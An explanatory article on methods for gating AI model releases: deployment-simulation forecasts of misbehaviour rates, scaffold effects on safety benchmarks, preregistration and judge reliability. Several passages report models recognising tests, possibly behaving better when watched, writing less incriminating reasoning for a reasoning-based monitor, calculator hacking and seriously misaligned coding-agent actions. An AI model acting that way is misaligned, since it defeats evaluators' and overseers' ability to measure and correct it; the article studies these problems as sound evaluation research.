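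For H2, the p-value of 0.047 means that 24 of the 512 combinations gave the simulation at least as large an advantage as the observed result. Williams and colleagues say this should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Challenging Prompts was also a weak baseline. About 97% of the simulation's advantage comes from three categories in which the fitted line's forecast was much too low. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 failed none of the difficult prompts, and from this the line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, compared with an actual rate of 11.4.

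A developer deciding on a release may only need to know whether a behaviour will become more common. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them. Challenging Prompts did so for seven, all of which the simulation also got right (one-sided McNemar's test, p = 0.03).

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because only four of the 13 changes concern GPT-5.4, and the team made the other nine forecasts after those models' releases. Three of the five cases concern extremism, where neither the old nor the new model failed any of the difficult prompts, so Challenging Prompts predicted no direction. Without those three, the count is two to none in the simulation's favour. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16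 times, a difference with a p-value of about 14%.

OpenAI also reports that the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than GPT-5.2's rates did in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation because it includes only categories where a forecast of no change misses by at least that factor. Nobody knows before the release which categories will change that much. In its summary, OpenAI emphasises the result for these categories and does not mention that H1 failed.

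Assuming that a new model will behave the same as the last one is useless as a release gate, however well that forecast scores, because it never predicts that an update will be worse. The simulation can predict this, but whether a developer should act on such a prediction depends on how large the simulation's errors are.

### How common must a new misbehaviour be?

The forecasts cover only known categories. H3 concerns misbehaviour that nobody has thought to track, and its threshold of about 0.003% comes from a power calculation.

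The team assumes that its audit finds every new type of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. If a type's true rate produced ten cases on average, chance would leave the sample with fewer than ten about 46% of the time, so the threshold has to be higher. The team allows for up to ten new types and accepts a 5% chance that any of those at the threshold falls short. A Bonferroni correction leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is therefore the rate θ at which

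P(fewer than 10 cases in N replies) = Σ C(N, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ = 0.005,

where k runs from 0 to 9 and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies out of N. For rare events this probability depends almost entirely on the expected number of cases, λ = Nθ:

e^(−λ) × Σ λᵏ / k! = 0.005.

The solution is λ = 20. With 700,000 replies, θ is 20/700,000, or 0.00286% (1 in 35,000). The table shows how changing one assumption affects the threshold.

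| Assumption | Threshold | About 1 in |
|---|---|---|
| As registered | 0.0029% | 35,000 |
| Up to 20 new types instead of ten | 0.0030% | 33,000 |
| Audit notices half of the cases and needs to notice ten | 0.0057% | 17,500 |
| Audit notices a tenth of the cases and needs to notice ten | 0.029% | 3,500 |
| 200,000 replies instead of 700,000 | 0.010% | 10,000 |

The audit's ability to notice cases matters far more than the limit on the number of types, which has little effect. The assumption that the audit never misses a type with ten cases would be modest if noticing one case were enough to identify the type. In that case, with 20 cases expected, an audit that independently noticed each case 27% of the time would miss the type only 0.5% of the time, compared with about 14% if it noticed each case 10% of the time.

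But the misses are unlikely to be independent. If the auditing model does not recognise a behaviour as wrong, it will miss every example, however large the sample. Williams and colleagues' only evidence on this point is calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. They found that their audit would have caught it before that release, but they describe this as limited evidence because the behaviour was relatively common.

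Planting examples of unfamiliar misbehaviour in the sample would test the assumption directly. Even if the audit found all ten of ten planted types, the zero-failure formula would still give an upper limit of 26% on the share of types it misses. Reducing that limit to 5% would require planting 59 types and finding them all.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new type of misbehaviour, as predicted in H3. But the audit took place after the release, so it could not have prevented a new type of misbehaviour from reaching users. Before a release, the developer has only the simulated replies, and with 200,000 of them the threshold is 0.01%.

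A simulation can also make a behaviour look much rarer than it is. Calculator hacking occurred in real use at 12 times H3's threshold, but the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, or about three cases in 200,000 replies. If the behaviour had been new in GPT-5.4, the pre-release audit would have had only about three examples to find.

### Measuring the forecast's error

OpenAI measures error by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller, so forecasts of half and double the actual rate both have an error of 2. It reports a median error of 1.5 across the releases it studied and says the largest errors can be roughly ten times as large. The error for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 21.

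This measure treats forecasts that are too high and too low alike, but only those that are too low can cause a release gate to pass an unsafe model. Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of more than 1.5, and all nine were too low.

The team separated two causes of error by running GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on conversations from its own deployment:

forecast / actual = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / actual rate).

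Both rates on conversations are simulated. The first ratio shows the effect of changes in what users ask, and the second that of differences between the simulation and the real product, such as a browser tool that behaves differently.

The simulation environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for at least a factor of eight in the error for calculator hacking. They suspect the main cause was generating replies through a different system from the one ChatGPT uses, and say they have since fixed this.

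A developer can't measure a new model's environment error until after the release, but it can use the old model's error to correct the forecast beforehand. GPT-5.2's simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000, while its real rate was 56.0. The simulation then forecast a rate of 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Multiplying this by 56.0/37.6 gives 54.4, which is much closer to the actual 63.4. Across the nine categories for which the team published the necessary figures, the same correction reduces the median error from about 1.5 to 1.25. However, it makes some forecasts worse, and this calculation was made after the real rates were known, so a developer should test the correction on a later release before relying on it.

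Changes in what users ask caused smaller errors, which more recent data might reduce. The median category varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to ChatGPT's system prompt may explain part of this. The conversations used for GPT-5.4 were between five weeks and three months old when it was released.

Outside auditors do not have OpenAI's conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44, up from 1.75 with OpenAI's own data, which was a smaller increase than the team had reason to expect. Using the WildChat simulation, the team could pick the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is good enough to look for large differences between companies' models, though the team tested only OpenAI's.

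### How forecast error widens a gate's limit

Suppose a developer will not release a model if a behaviour might occur in more than 25 of every 100,000 replies, and a simulation finds 20 cases in 200,000 replies, or 10 per 100,000. Allowing only for sampling error, the 95% upper limit is 14.5 per 100,000. The developer can then multiply this limit by the factor by which a past forecast was wrong. The last column of the table shows how many of GPT-5.4's 20 actual rates were no higher than the forecast multiplied by the same factor.

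| Allowance for forecast error | Upper limit per 100,000 | GPT-5.4 categories covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 8 of 20 |
| 1.5 (typical error) | 22 | 11 of 20 |
| 3.6 (second-largest GPT-5.4 error) | 52 | 19 of 20 |
| 21 (largest GPT-5.4 error) | 305 | 20 of 20 |

The model passes with the typical error and fails with either of the larger ones. The typical error is too lenient for a gate, since nine of the 20 actual rates exceeded their forecasts by more than that. The largest error makes the gate impossible to pass at this sample size. Even with no cases in 200,000 replies, the upper limit would be 1.5 per 100,000, and multiplying it by 21 gives 31 per 100,000. To pass, the developer would need about 252,000 replies with no cases.

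An allowance that covers 19 of 20 categories is a reasonable compromise, with a separate, larger one for behaviours that depend on tools. The first allowance is slightly too cautious because past errors already include some sampling error. More simulated replies would lower the limit of 14.5 towards 10 but would not reduce the multiplier. OpenAI acknowledges that if the method is known to make occasional large errors, the developer will hesitate to act on a predicted increase because it may be an artefact.

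### Can models recognise the simulation?

If a model recognises that it is being tested, this can also bias a forecast. To check for this, Williams and colleagues compared real conversations with GPT-5.2, simulated ones and several traditional evaluations. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify each conversation as real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario.

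| Conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Alignment evaluations | 99.99–100% | 1.2–26.8% | 62–76% |
| Capability evaluations | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29% |

With more than 200,000 conversations in each group, the gap between 5.38% and 5.12% is about four standard errors, which is statistically significant. But its 95% interval is 0.14 to 0.38 points, so the two groups would easily pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1 point. The forecast only needs the model to take a conversation for a test about equally often in the simulation and in real use. If the model behaves better in the 5% of conversations that resemble tests, the misbehaviour rate falls by about the same amount in both.

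The figures are weaker evidence about behaviour, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it while working. On the capability evaluations, the classifier labelled almost every conversation as a test, yet the model's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test. The classifier seemed to rely mostly on format, such as exam-style questions. The near-100% figures therefore show that a model could treat traditional evaluations differently, but not how much its misbehaviour rate would change if it did.

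It is also uncertain whether recognising a test would make a model behave better or worse. When OpenAI studied the training of its earlier model o3, metagaming accompanied both good and bad behaviour. In one test scenario, metagaming fell from 55% to 3% of samples between a late stage of training and the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95% to under 1%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing its metagaming down. In another scenario, both rates rose. To adjust a score for the effect of test recognition, a developer needs an experiment that changes what the model believes about being tested and measures the difference in behaviour.

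### Deployment simulation in later releases

OpenAI piloted the simulation when it released GPT-5.4. The system card gives a forecast harassment rate of 46.6 per 100,000. This was closer to the actual rate of 63.4 than the 36.5 from the improved simulation in April. OpenAI described the forecasts as mainly a check for worrying regressions and said it would have investigated a more substantial deterioration, but did not specify how large. It made similar estimates for GPT-5.5.

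OpenAI changed its method for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its next series. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company simulated GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kind of traffic and compared the two simulated rates, so that errors affecting both models equally would cancel out. It used Fisher's exact test, which compares two counts without relying on the bell curve, at a two-sided level of 10% with no correction for multiple comparisons. If behaviour had not changed, 20 such tests would produce at most two false alarms on average, which is reasonable for a check meant to catch regressions.

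The test flagged a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI released the model, saying it still met the company's "safety bar" in this area, but did not give the bar as a number. OpenAI also measured the simulation's environment error on GPT-5.5. The median was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the latter errors were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much. A developer that keeps improving its simulation may never build up a record of errors for the version it is using.

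Coding agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems. To simulate them, OpenAI has a second model imitate the tools' responses. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this simulation of OpenAI's internal use predicted an increase in seriously misaligned actions over GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. This is one of the better confirmations of the method, though OpenAI did not publish the counts in the card's text.

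OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the next model, GPT-6 Astra, on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 73 of Sol's trajectories and 34 of Astra's for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. That is a reduction of 53%, with a 95% interval of roughly 30–69% if the two counts are independent.

Test recognition could explain part of the difference. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of trajectories, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed such awareness, the reduction was still about 57%. If Astra behaved perfectly on the 9.6% and would otherwise have misbehaved there at Sol's average rate, awareness prevented about seven flags, and Astra would have had 41 flags without it, against Sol's 73. For awareness to explain the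 whole difference, Astra would have to misbehave on those tasks at more than five times Sol's average rate when unaware of being tested. This is possible if models recognise tests mainly on the tasks most likely to elicit misbehaviour. Neither calculation covers awareness that the model does not write down.

The monitor may be a larger problem. It judges misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor caught half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, the two models' true rates would be almost the same. OpenAI argues that many severe actions would be incriminating even without the reasoning, so a difference that large is less likely for the flags counted here. People could measure the difference by reviewing a sample of both models' actions without the reasoning.

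## Safety scores that changed with the answer format

Developers usually run safety evaluations on a bare model, which receives a question and answers it. In products, the model often works inside a *scaffold*, software that may give it tools, have another model criticise its drafts or split its task into parts. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether scaffolds change safety scores. One scaffold appeared to make models much less safe, but part of the drop in scores probably occurred because the scaffold removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. The figures below come from the October 2026 revision, which withdrew or weakened several claims Gringras had made in February.

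### Three scaffolds and four benchmarks

The study covered three open-weight or European models (DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 4 Maverick) and three from the largest American laboratories (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6). Each answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds:

- *ReAct*: the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator.
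- *Multi-agent*: a second copy of the model criticises the draft, and the first copy may revise it once.
- *Map-reduce*: the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls to the model ("workers") answer them, and a final call combines their answers.

Gringras analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 planned answers to the 2,617 questions, and excluded the other 2,696, mostly because the wrong Gemini model had produced them. The table shows how each scaffold changed the share of safe answers, in percentage points.

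| Benchmark | Questions | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 800 | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) | 500 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusing the right requests) | 500 | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All | 2,617 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Map-reduce lowered the overall score by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one extra failure for every 14 cases (1/0.073). The size of the drop depends on the mix of questions and models. If the four benchmarks counted equally, it would be 5.2 points, or one extra failure in 19 cases. Gringras built the evaluation software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and leaving that model out reduces the drop to 5.6 points.

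The preregistered equivalence margin was ±2 points, which Gringras considered the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. The 90% intervals for ReAct and multi-agent on the overall score both fall within this margin, at −1.2 to −0.3 and −1.4 to −0.3. On the separate benchmarks, only four of the 12 comparisons meet the same test. The multi-agent scaffold's accuracy on BBQ questions whose passage contained the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, but a release gate that tested only the overall score would miss this loss because a gain on TruthfulQA offsets much of the scaffold's loss on BBQ.

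The study was large enough to apply a 2-point margin to the overall scores, but not to one model's score on one benchmark. With 500 questions and a safe rate of 90%, the minimum detectable effect for that score is 5.8 points. The February version gave 4.4 points, which does not match the unpaired formula. Without pairing, detecting a 2-point drop would take about 3,840 questions per condition.

### Doubts about a combined safety score

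Gringras also asked whether one combined score could rank the models reliably. The *generalizability coefficient*, G, estimates the share of variation in the models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between models rather than the particular benchmarks and scaffolds used. A value of 1 means the scores would rank the models the same way on other benchmarks and scaffolds, and 0 means they give no information about that ranking.

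The reliability estimate, G, was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Gringras concludes that developers should not base release decisions on a single combined score. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because the estimate comes from only five models and the interval includes values that would indicate very good reliability. In February, when the estimate was zero, Gringras called separate reporting "a mathematical necessity" in a post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. Removing faulty records raised the estimate, and leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises it further, to 0.58.

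A better reason to distrust a combined score is that opposite changes in different models can cancel out. Under map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4, while the average over all models barely changed. Testing more models would narrow the interval around G, but an average would still hide changes like these.

### What the preregistration recorded

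*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports that three of five preregistered predictions about the direction of effects failed. Gringras predicted that the multi-agent critic would make models refuse more harmless requests, but they refused fewer. The second failed prediction was that TruthfulQA scores would stay the same under every scaffold, but map-reduce lowered them by 19.5 points. The third was that safety would decline steadily as scaffolds became more complex, but it stayed nearly flat and then dropped under map-reduce.

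The October version changes this count slightly. Refusals of harmless requests now rise from 30.9% to 32.0% with the critic, a difference that could easily be chance. The prediction about these refusals is therefore no longer contradicted, but it is still unconfirmed. The prediction that scaffolds would make models answer "unknown" more often on BBQ held for the critic but not for ReAct. Only the prediction that the critic would reduce sycophancy clearly succeeded.

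A second registration was meant to provide independent confirmation. It covered a different question, whether instructions to review an answer for bias or misconceptions change the score. It specified 600 questions that the main study had not used, and the version that Gringras posted in February described the sample as fresh. The October version acknowledges that all 600 questions were also in the main study and that the analysis left out the registered tests, so it calls the results descriptive.

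That experiment is still a good example of how to isolate a confound. Each scaffold called the model four times, and only the wording of the instructions differed. Neutral instructions moved BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. Aggressive instructions to check for bias lowered it by 2.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) to 22 points (Mistral), partly because models more often answered "unknown" when the passage contained the answer. The extra calls alone therefore cannot explain the loss.

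### Restoring the missing answer options

To find out why map-reduce lowered scores, Gringras recorded the input to each model call. Half of the 150 original questions in this check had answer options, but the options appeared in only eight of 423 worker inputs. The workers were answering open questions, and the final call had to convert their answers into a letter choice.

The confound test restored the options to every worker's prompt. Five models answered 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions under this version, and Gringras compared the results with their earlier answers to the same questions. The share of the drop recovered is

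(score with options restored − map-reduce score) / (direct score − map-reduce score).

For Claude Opus 4.6, restoring the options recovered (186 − 157) / (189 − 157), or 91%, of the drop. The measured residual is the rest of the drop, 189 − 186, or three questions in 200. The table gives the residuals in percentage points, with 90% intervals from the unpaired formula.

| Model | Safe answers: direct | Map-reduce | Options restored | Drop recovered | Measured residual |
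|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% | 1.5 (−2.5 to 5.5) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% | 10.5 (3.5 to 17.5) |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% | 6.5 (0.1 to 12.9) |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% | 9.0 (2.9 to 15.1) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% | 7.5 (0.4 to 14.6) |

Gringras's February version reported that restoring the options recovered 40–89% of the drop, and the revised range is 40–91%. Both ranges exclude Llama 4. The February version treated Llama 4's drop as too small to analyse, but the revised counts show that it was 7.5 points and that restoring the options recovered none of it.

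For a release gate, the residual matters more than the share recovered. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered almost everything, yet the upper limit on its residual is 5.5 points. A paired analysis would narrow the interval, but the upper limit would still be about 2.9 points even if the two versions disagreed on only three questions, the fewest possible. No model in the table could pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. Claude Opus 4.6 would fail mainly because 200 questions is too small a sample.

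The residual has no known cause. In February Gringras attributed it to "genuine alignment effects", meaning that splitting the task had made the models behave less safely. The October version drops this explanation because the test changed the options and also told the workers to consider them. The residual could include the effect of that instruction, harm from splitting the task, other confounds and chance. Longer reasoning is an unlikely cause. When five models reasoned at length without splitting the task, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points on the same questions.

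Whether a developer should subtract the effect of a confound depends on the product. If users will ask open questions, there are no answer options to lose, so the part of the drop caused by losing them is weak evidence of how the model will behave in use. If a company plans to run multiple-choice forms through this scaffold, its users will experience the whole drop.

### A control with ten questions

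After discovering the missing options, Gringras designed another experiment on answer format. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, directly and through a scaffold that showed every worker the full question.

| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
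| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The answer format can even change which model looks safer. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in multiple-choice form, with 57% non-sycophantic answers compared with 42% for Claude Opus 4.6. In open-ended form, Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher, with 75% compared with 60% for GPT-5.2.

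However, the experiment changed the scoring method along with the answer format. A program read the letter in the multiple-choice answers, while a judge graded the open-ended ones, so a lenient judge could produce part of the difference. The February version reported a BBQ difference of 16.2 points, more than three times the revised figure, because its multiple-choice score was 83.0%.

The control was meant to rule out a lenient judge, but its ten questions were too few to do so. If the judge were generally too generous, open-ended scores should also have been higher on facts about AI, but they were 1 point lower. The 95% interval runs from −16 to +15 points, so the result is compatible with a judge that added 10 points to every benchmark. The interval implies a standard error of 7.9 points and an MDE of about 22 points. In February, Gringras had put the MDE at about 5 points. Detecting a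 2-point effect would take about 1,200 such questions.

*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* described the format experiment as separately preregistered and confirmatory. The October version calls it exploratory, although Gringras fixed the design before collecting the data.

### How to design a confound test

A developer can avoid most of these problems by planning a confound test as carefully as the main evaluation:

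1. **Name the confound and the direction of its effect.** "The scaffold removes answer options, which lowers the score" is specific enough to test, while "the format may matter" is not.
2. **Check that it occurs.** Reading what the workers received was cheap and showed that the options really were missing.
3. **Vary only the confound.** If restoring the options requires a new instruction, a further condition should include the instruction without the options. Both formats should have the same kind of scoring.
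4. **Fix the sample size and the decision rule.** The sample should be large enough to detect an effect that could change the release decision, which is usually much smaller than the margin.
5. **Report the effect with its interval, whatever its size.** For a comparison of two models, the relevant effect is the change in the gap between them.

A null result from a confound test only limits how large the effect can be. Suppose a model answers 500 prompts in two formats, and the verdict changes on 10% of them, equally often in each direction. The estimated effect of format is zero, but its one-sided 95% upper limit is 1.645 × √(0.10/500), or 2.3 points, so the test can't rule out an effect larger than a 2-point margin. Lowering the limit to half a point would take about 10,800 prompts at the same rate of change.

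The same steps apply to a model's recognition of tests, which OpenAI measured for GPT-5.2 without varying it.

### A gate with a 2-point margin

Suppose a developer will accept a worsening of at most 2 points. The evaluation measures a worsening of 0.4 points, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 1.3. A separate confound test estimates that the answer format hides another 0.3 points of worsening, with an upper limit of 0.8. The developer could combine the results in three ways.

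| Rule | Calculation | Upper limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore a confound whose effect is not significant | 1.3 | 1.3 points | Release |
| Correct the estimate and combine the standard errors | 0.4 + 0.3 + √(0.9² + 0.5²) | 1.7 | Release |
| Add the two upper limits | 1.3 + 0.8 | 2.1 | Block |

The 0.9 and 0.5 in the middle row are the distances from the estimates to their upper limits, each equal to 1.645 standard errors. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined distance is the square root of the sum of the squared distances, or 1.03 points.

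Combining the standard errors is correct if the evaluation and the confound test use separate prompts, because their errors are then independent. Adding the upper limits is correct only if the two errors always rise and fall together. If the errors are independent, adding the limits makes the gate stricter than intended, so a model that is worse by exactly 2 points passes about 1.3% of the time instead of 5%. A model that is no worse than its predecessor also passes less often, 83% of the time compared with 94% when the standard errors are combined.

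Ignoring a confound when its estimate is not significant is the worst choice, because a smaller confound test is less likely to find a significant effect. Here the estimate of 0.3 is only one standard error from zero, so the developer would leave it out. Combining the standard errors instead gives the developer a reason to use more prompts in the confound test. With a quarter of the prompts, that test's upper limit would be 1 point above its estimate instead of 0.5, the combined limit would rise to about 2.05, and the gate would block the model.

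All three rules could look reasonable in a report written after the results, and one of them reverses the decision, so the developer has to choose the rule before seeing the data. It should also list the confounds that count. With four confounds, each with an estimate of zero and an upper limit of 0.5 points, adding the limits gives 3.3 points and combining the standard errors gives 1.7.

### When running another experiment costs pennies

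Preregistration works best when data are expensive. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that studies of model behaviour are unusually vulnerable to a hidden search for favourable results. Psychologists can also design a study in many ways, but each new version requires more participants. Standard benchmarks are cheap to run, but their questions and scoring are largely fixed. A study with custom prompts is cheap and flexible, so a researcher can try hundreds of versions and report only one.

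Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of a study to show how much design choices can affect the result. The study measured *anchoring*, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate towards it. The versions differed in the model family, the system prompt, the question, how far the irrelevant number was from a sensible answer, how the model received that number and how the analysis treated outliers. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong effects in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed anchoring and present their agreement as a robustness check.

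Vaccaro proposes a registration form on which researchers report exact model versions, complete prompts, settings, limits on retries, and rules for refusals and unreadable answers. They would also report the history of their pilot tests, though nobody outside the team can check it. If a researcher tried fifteen prompts before choosing one, readers should know, because the chosen prompt may have done best by luck.

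This gap lets a researcher run the whole study in secret and register whichever version worked. To close it, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that the study be registered for a model that does not yet exist. The researcher develops the method on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying release.

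The test of this idea ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, using two questions with known answers. In the first, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which none should have been. In the second, they judged which of two days of meals had fewer calories, and should have picked the later day about half the time. A combination was counted as misleading if models judged at least 3% of the reviews to be AI-written or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

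Combinations that misled on one model did not mislead on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%, 95% interval 54–88%) and 32 of 44 for the meals (72.7%, 95% interval 58–84%). The researchers also registered their own study on 25 March 2026, six days before the release of Grok 4.20. Six of the seven combinations that had misled on the previous model did not mislead on Grok 4.20, though with only seven cases the 95% interval is 49–97%.

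These percentages understate how well the method removes the advantage of searching, at least in the meal task. There, 24% of all 184 usable results reached the threshold, and combinations that had misled on one model reached it on the next only slightly more often, 27% of the time. But a false positive rate of 27% is far too high for a release gate. The rate is this high because of the threshold. With 100 pairs of days, chance alone often moves the share by 3 points, and Thomas and colleagues note that a test at the 5% level would require 59%. Registering for a future model prevents selection, but the study still needs an adequate sample and a sensible threshold.

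The protection held up fairly well when the researchers imitated someone trying to defeat it. They chose either the combination that was most misleading on the current model or the one that had misled most often so far, and both strategies still failed at least 60% of the time. When they built a true difference into the meal data, a test on the next model detected it about as often as a repeat test on the same model. For half of the possible registration dates, the wait for the next release would have been 10 days or less.

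Developers can easily apply this idea to release decisions because they know that a new model is coming. They can develop the prompts, scoring and margin on older models and register them before the candidate finishes training. Two rules need to change. Thomas and colleagues discard a model if more than half of its answers are unusable and move on to the next one, but a developer should count that result as a failure to pass. The rule for choosing the first qualifying model must also change, because the developer controls which model comes next and could keep retraining a failed candidate, calling each new version the first qualifying model, until one passes.

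### Choices that look like technical details

A registration that names only the benchmark and the model leaves many choices open. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks, including BBQ, TruthfulQA and XSTest. They varied the prompt template, the randomness of the answers, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method, which gave 612 combinations of model, benchmark and settings.

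On every benchmark, changing the settings could reverse which of two models looked safer. On XSTest, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared under some settings, and five still appeared when the researchers kept only the more standard settings. On three of the four benchmarks with free-form answers, the settings explained at least as much of the variation in scores as the choice of model did.

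These reversals are partly a sample-size problem. Li and colleagues used about 295 questions per benchmark and counted any difference as a reversal, even of one question. Nearly equal models will swap places easily, and their order would be uncertain even under fixed settings. The findings also apply only to small models compressed to 4 bits.

For a gate with a fixed threshold, Li and colleagues calculate how often two settings lead to different decisions. If n settings are available and a model passes under a share p of them, two different settings chosen at random disagree with probability

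2p(1 − p) × n/(n − 1).

If a model passes under 36 of 48 settings, two evaluators who each pick a setting at random have a 38% chance of reaching opposite decisions. The developer can avoid this by registering the settings closest to those of the product, or by registering a few settings and requiring the model to pass under each.

Three widely used evaluation packages gave the same model scores that differed by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, although they were nominally running the same tests. The scores differed because the packages measure different things. For example, one compares the probabilities the model assigns to each full answer, while another compares only those for the letters A to D. The developer should therefore deposit the evaluation code as well as name the benchmark in the registration.

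### Objections to preregistration

Registering a plan in advance can lock in its mistakes. The 500 questions that Gringras first registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to be factual questions about AI. Registration can also miss errors in the code. In a side experiment, the code read the "I" in "I can determine that" as a choice of option I. This error helped produce a gap of 48 points between two agent frameworks, which shrank to 15 after the correction. Registration would not have caught the error, which was found only by reading the raw answers. A developer should therefore run the complete evaluation on an old model before registering the plan, and allow dated amendments. Gringras added real sycophancy questions in an addendum and kept the factual ones as a control.

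A plan may also discourage people from following up surprises. The discovery of the missing answer options was one such surprise, and it was more useful than most of the registered predictions. People can still do such work under preregistration, but they should treat what they find as a hypothesis until a new sample confirms it. An unexpected problem can still justify delaying a release, but a model that failed its test should not be released because someone found an unexpected excuse for the failure.

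Registration is also easy to ignore. Gringras's plan listed 29 choices in the analysis that might affect the results, but the main robustness check varied only three. The February version described a sample as fresh when it was not. Readers could catch both problems by comparing the study with the public plan, but only if someone does the check, so a company's release gate needs a person outside the release team who compares the analysis with the plan and can reject the analysis.

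A developer could train its next model on published test prompts, deliberately or by accident. To reduce this risk, the developer can keep the prompts private and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the prompt file that changes if anyone edits the file. Auditors can later use the hash to confirm that the prompts are the registered ones. The hash cannot prove that the developer kept the prompts out of training, so an outside evaluator should hold them if the stakes are high.

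The evidence that preregistration improves research is encouraging but indirect. Vaccaro cites reviews finding that preregistered studies of people report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Less selective reporting would produce this pattern, but researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful, or may test hypotheses that are less likely to be true.

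## An AI judge that failed its preregistered gates

Preregistering a gate does not help if the judge could never have passed it. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) describes a project that stopped before testing its hypothesis because its AI judge failed two such gates.

Zhu and Zhang wanted to know whether a judge can predict from part of a solution whether the final answer will be right. A language model wrote four step-by-step solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, received the first quarter, half, three quarters or all of a solution and estimated the probability that its answer was correct. Before using these estimates, Zhu and Zhang tested whether the judge was consistent.

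| Test | Measure | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the same solutions again in the same session | Median rank correlation | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Send identical requests again at least 24 hours later | Same complete ranking | 99% | 78% |

A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. In the same-session test, the correlation was below 0.90 for 29 of 31 groups of solutions. The replay test used a different task, in which the judge ranked ten solutions in a single response. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 of these requests twice, and 22 got a different ranking the second time.

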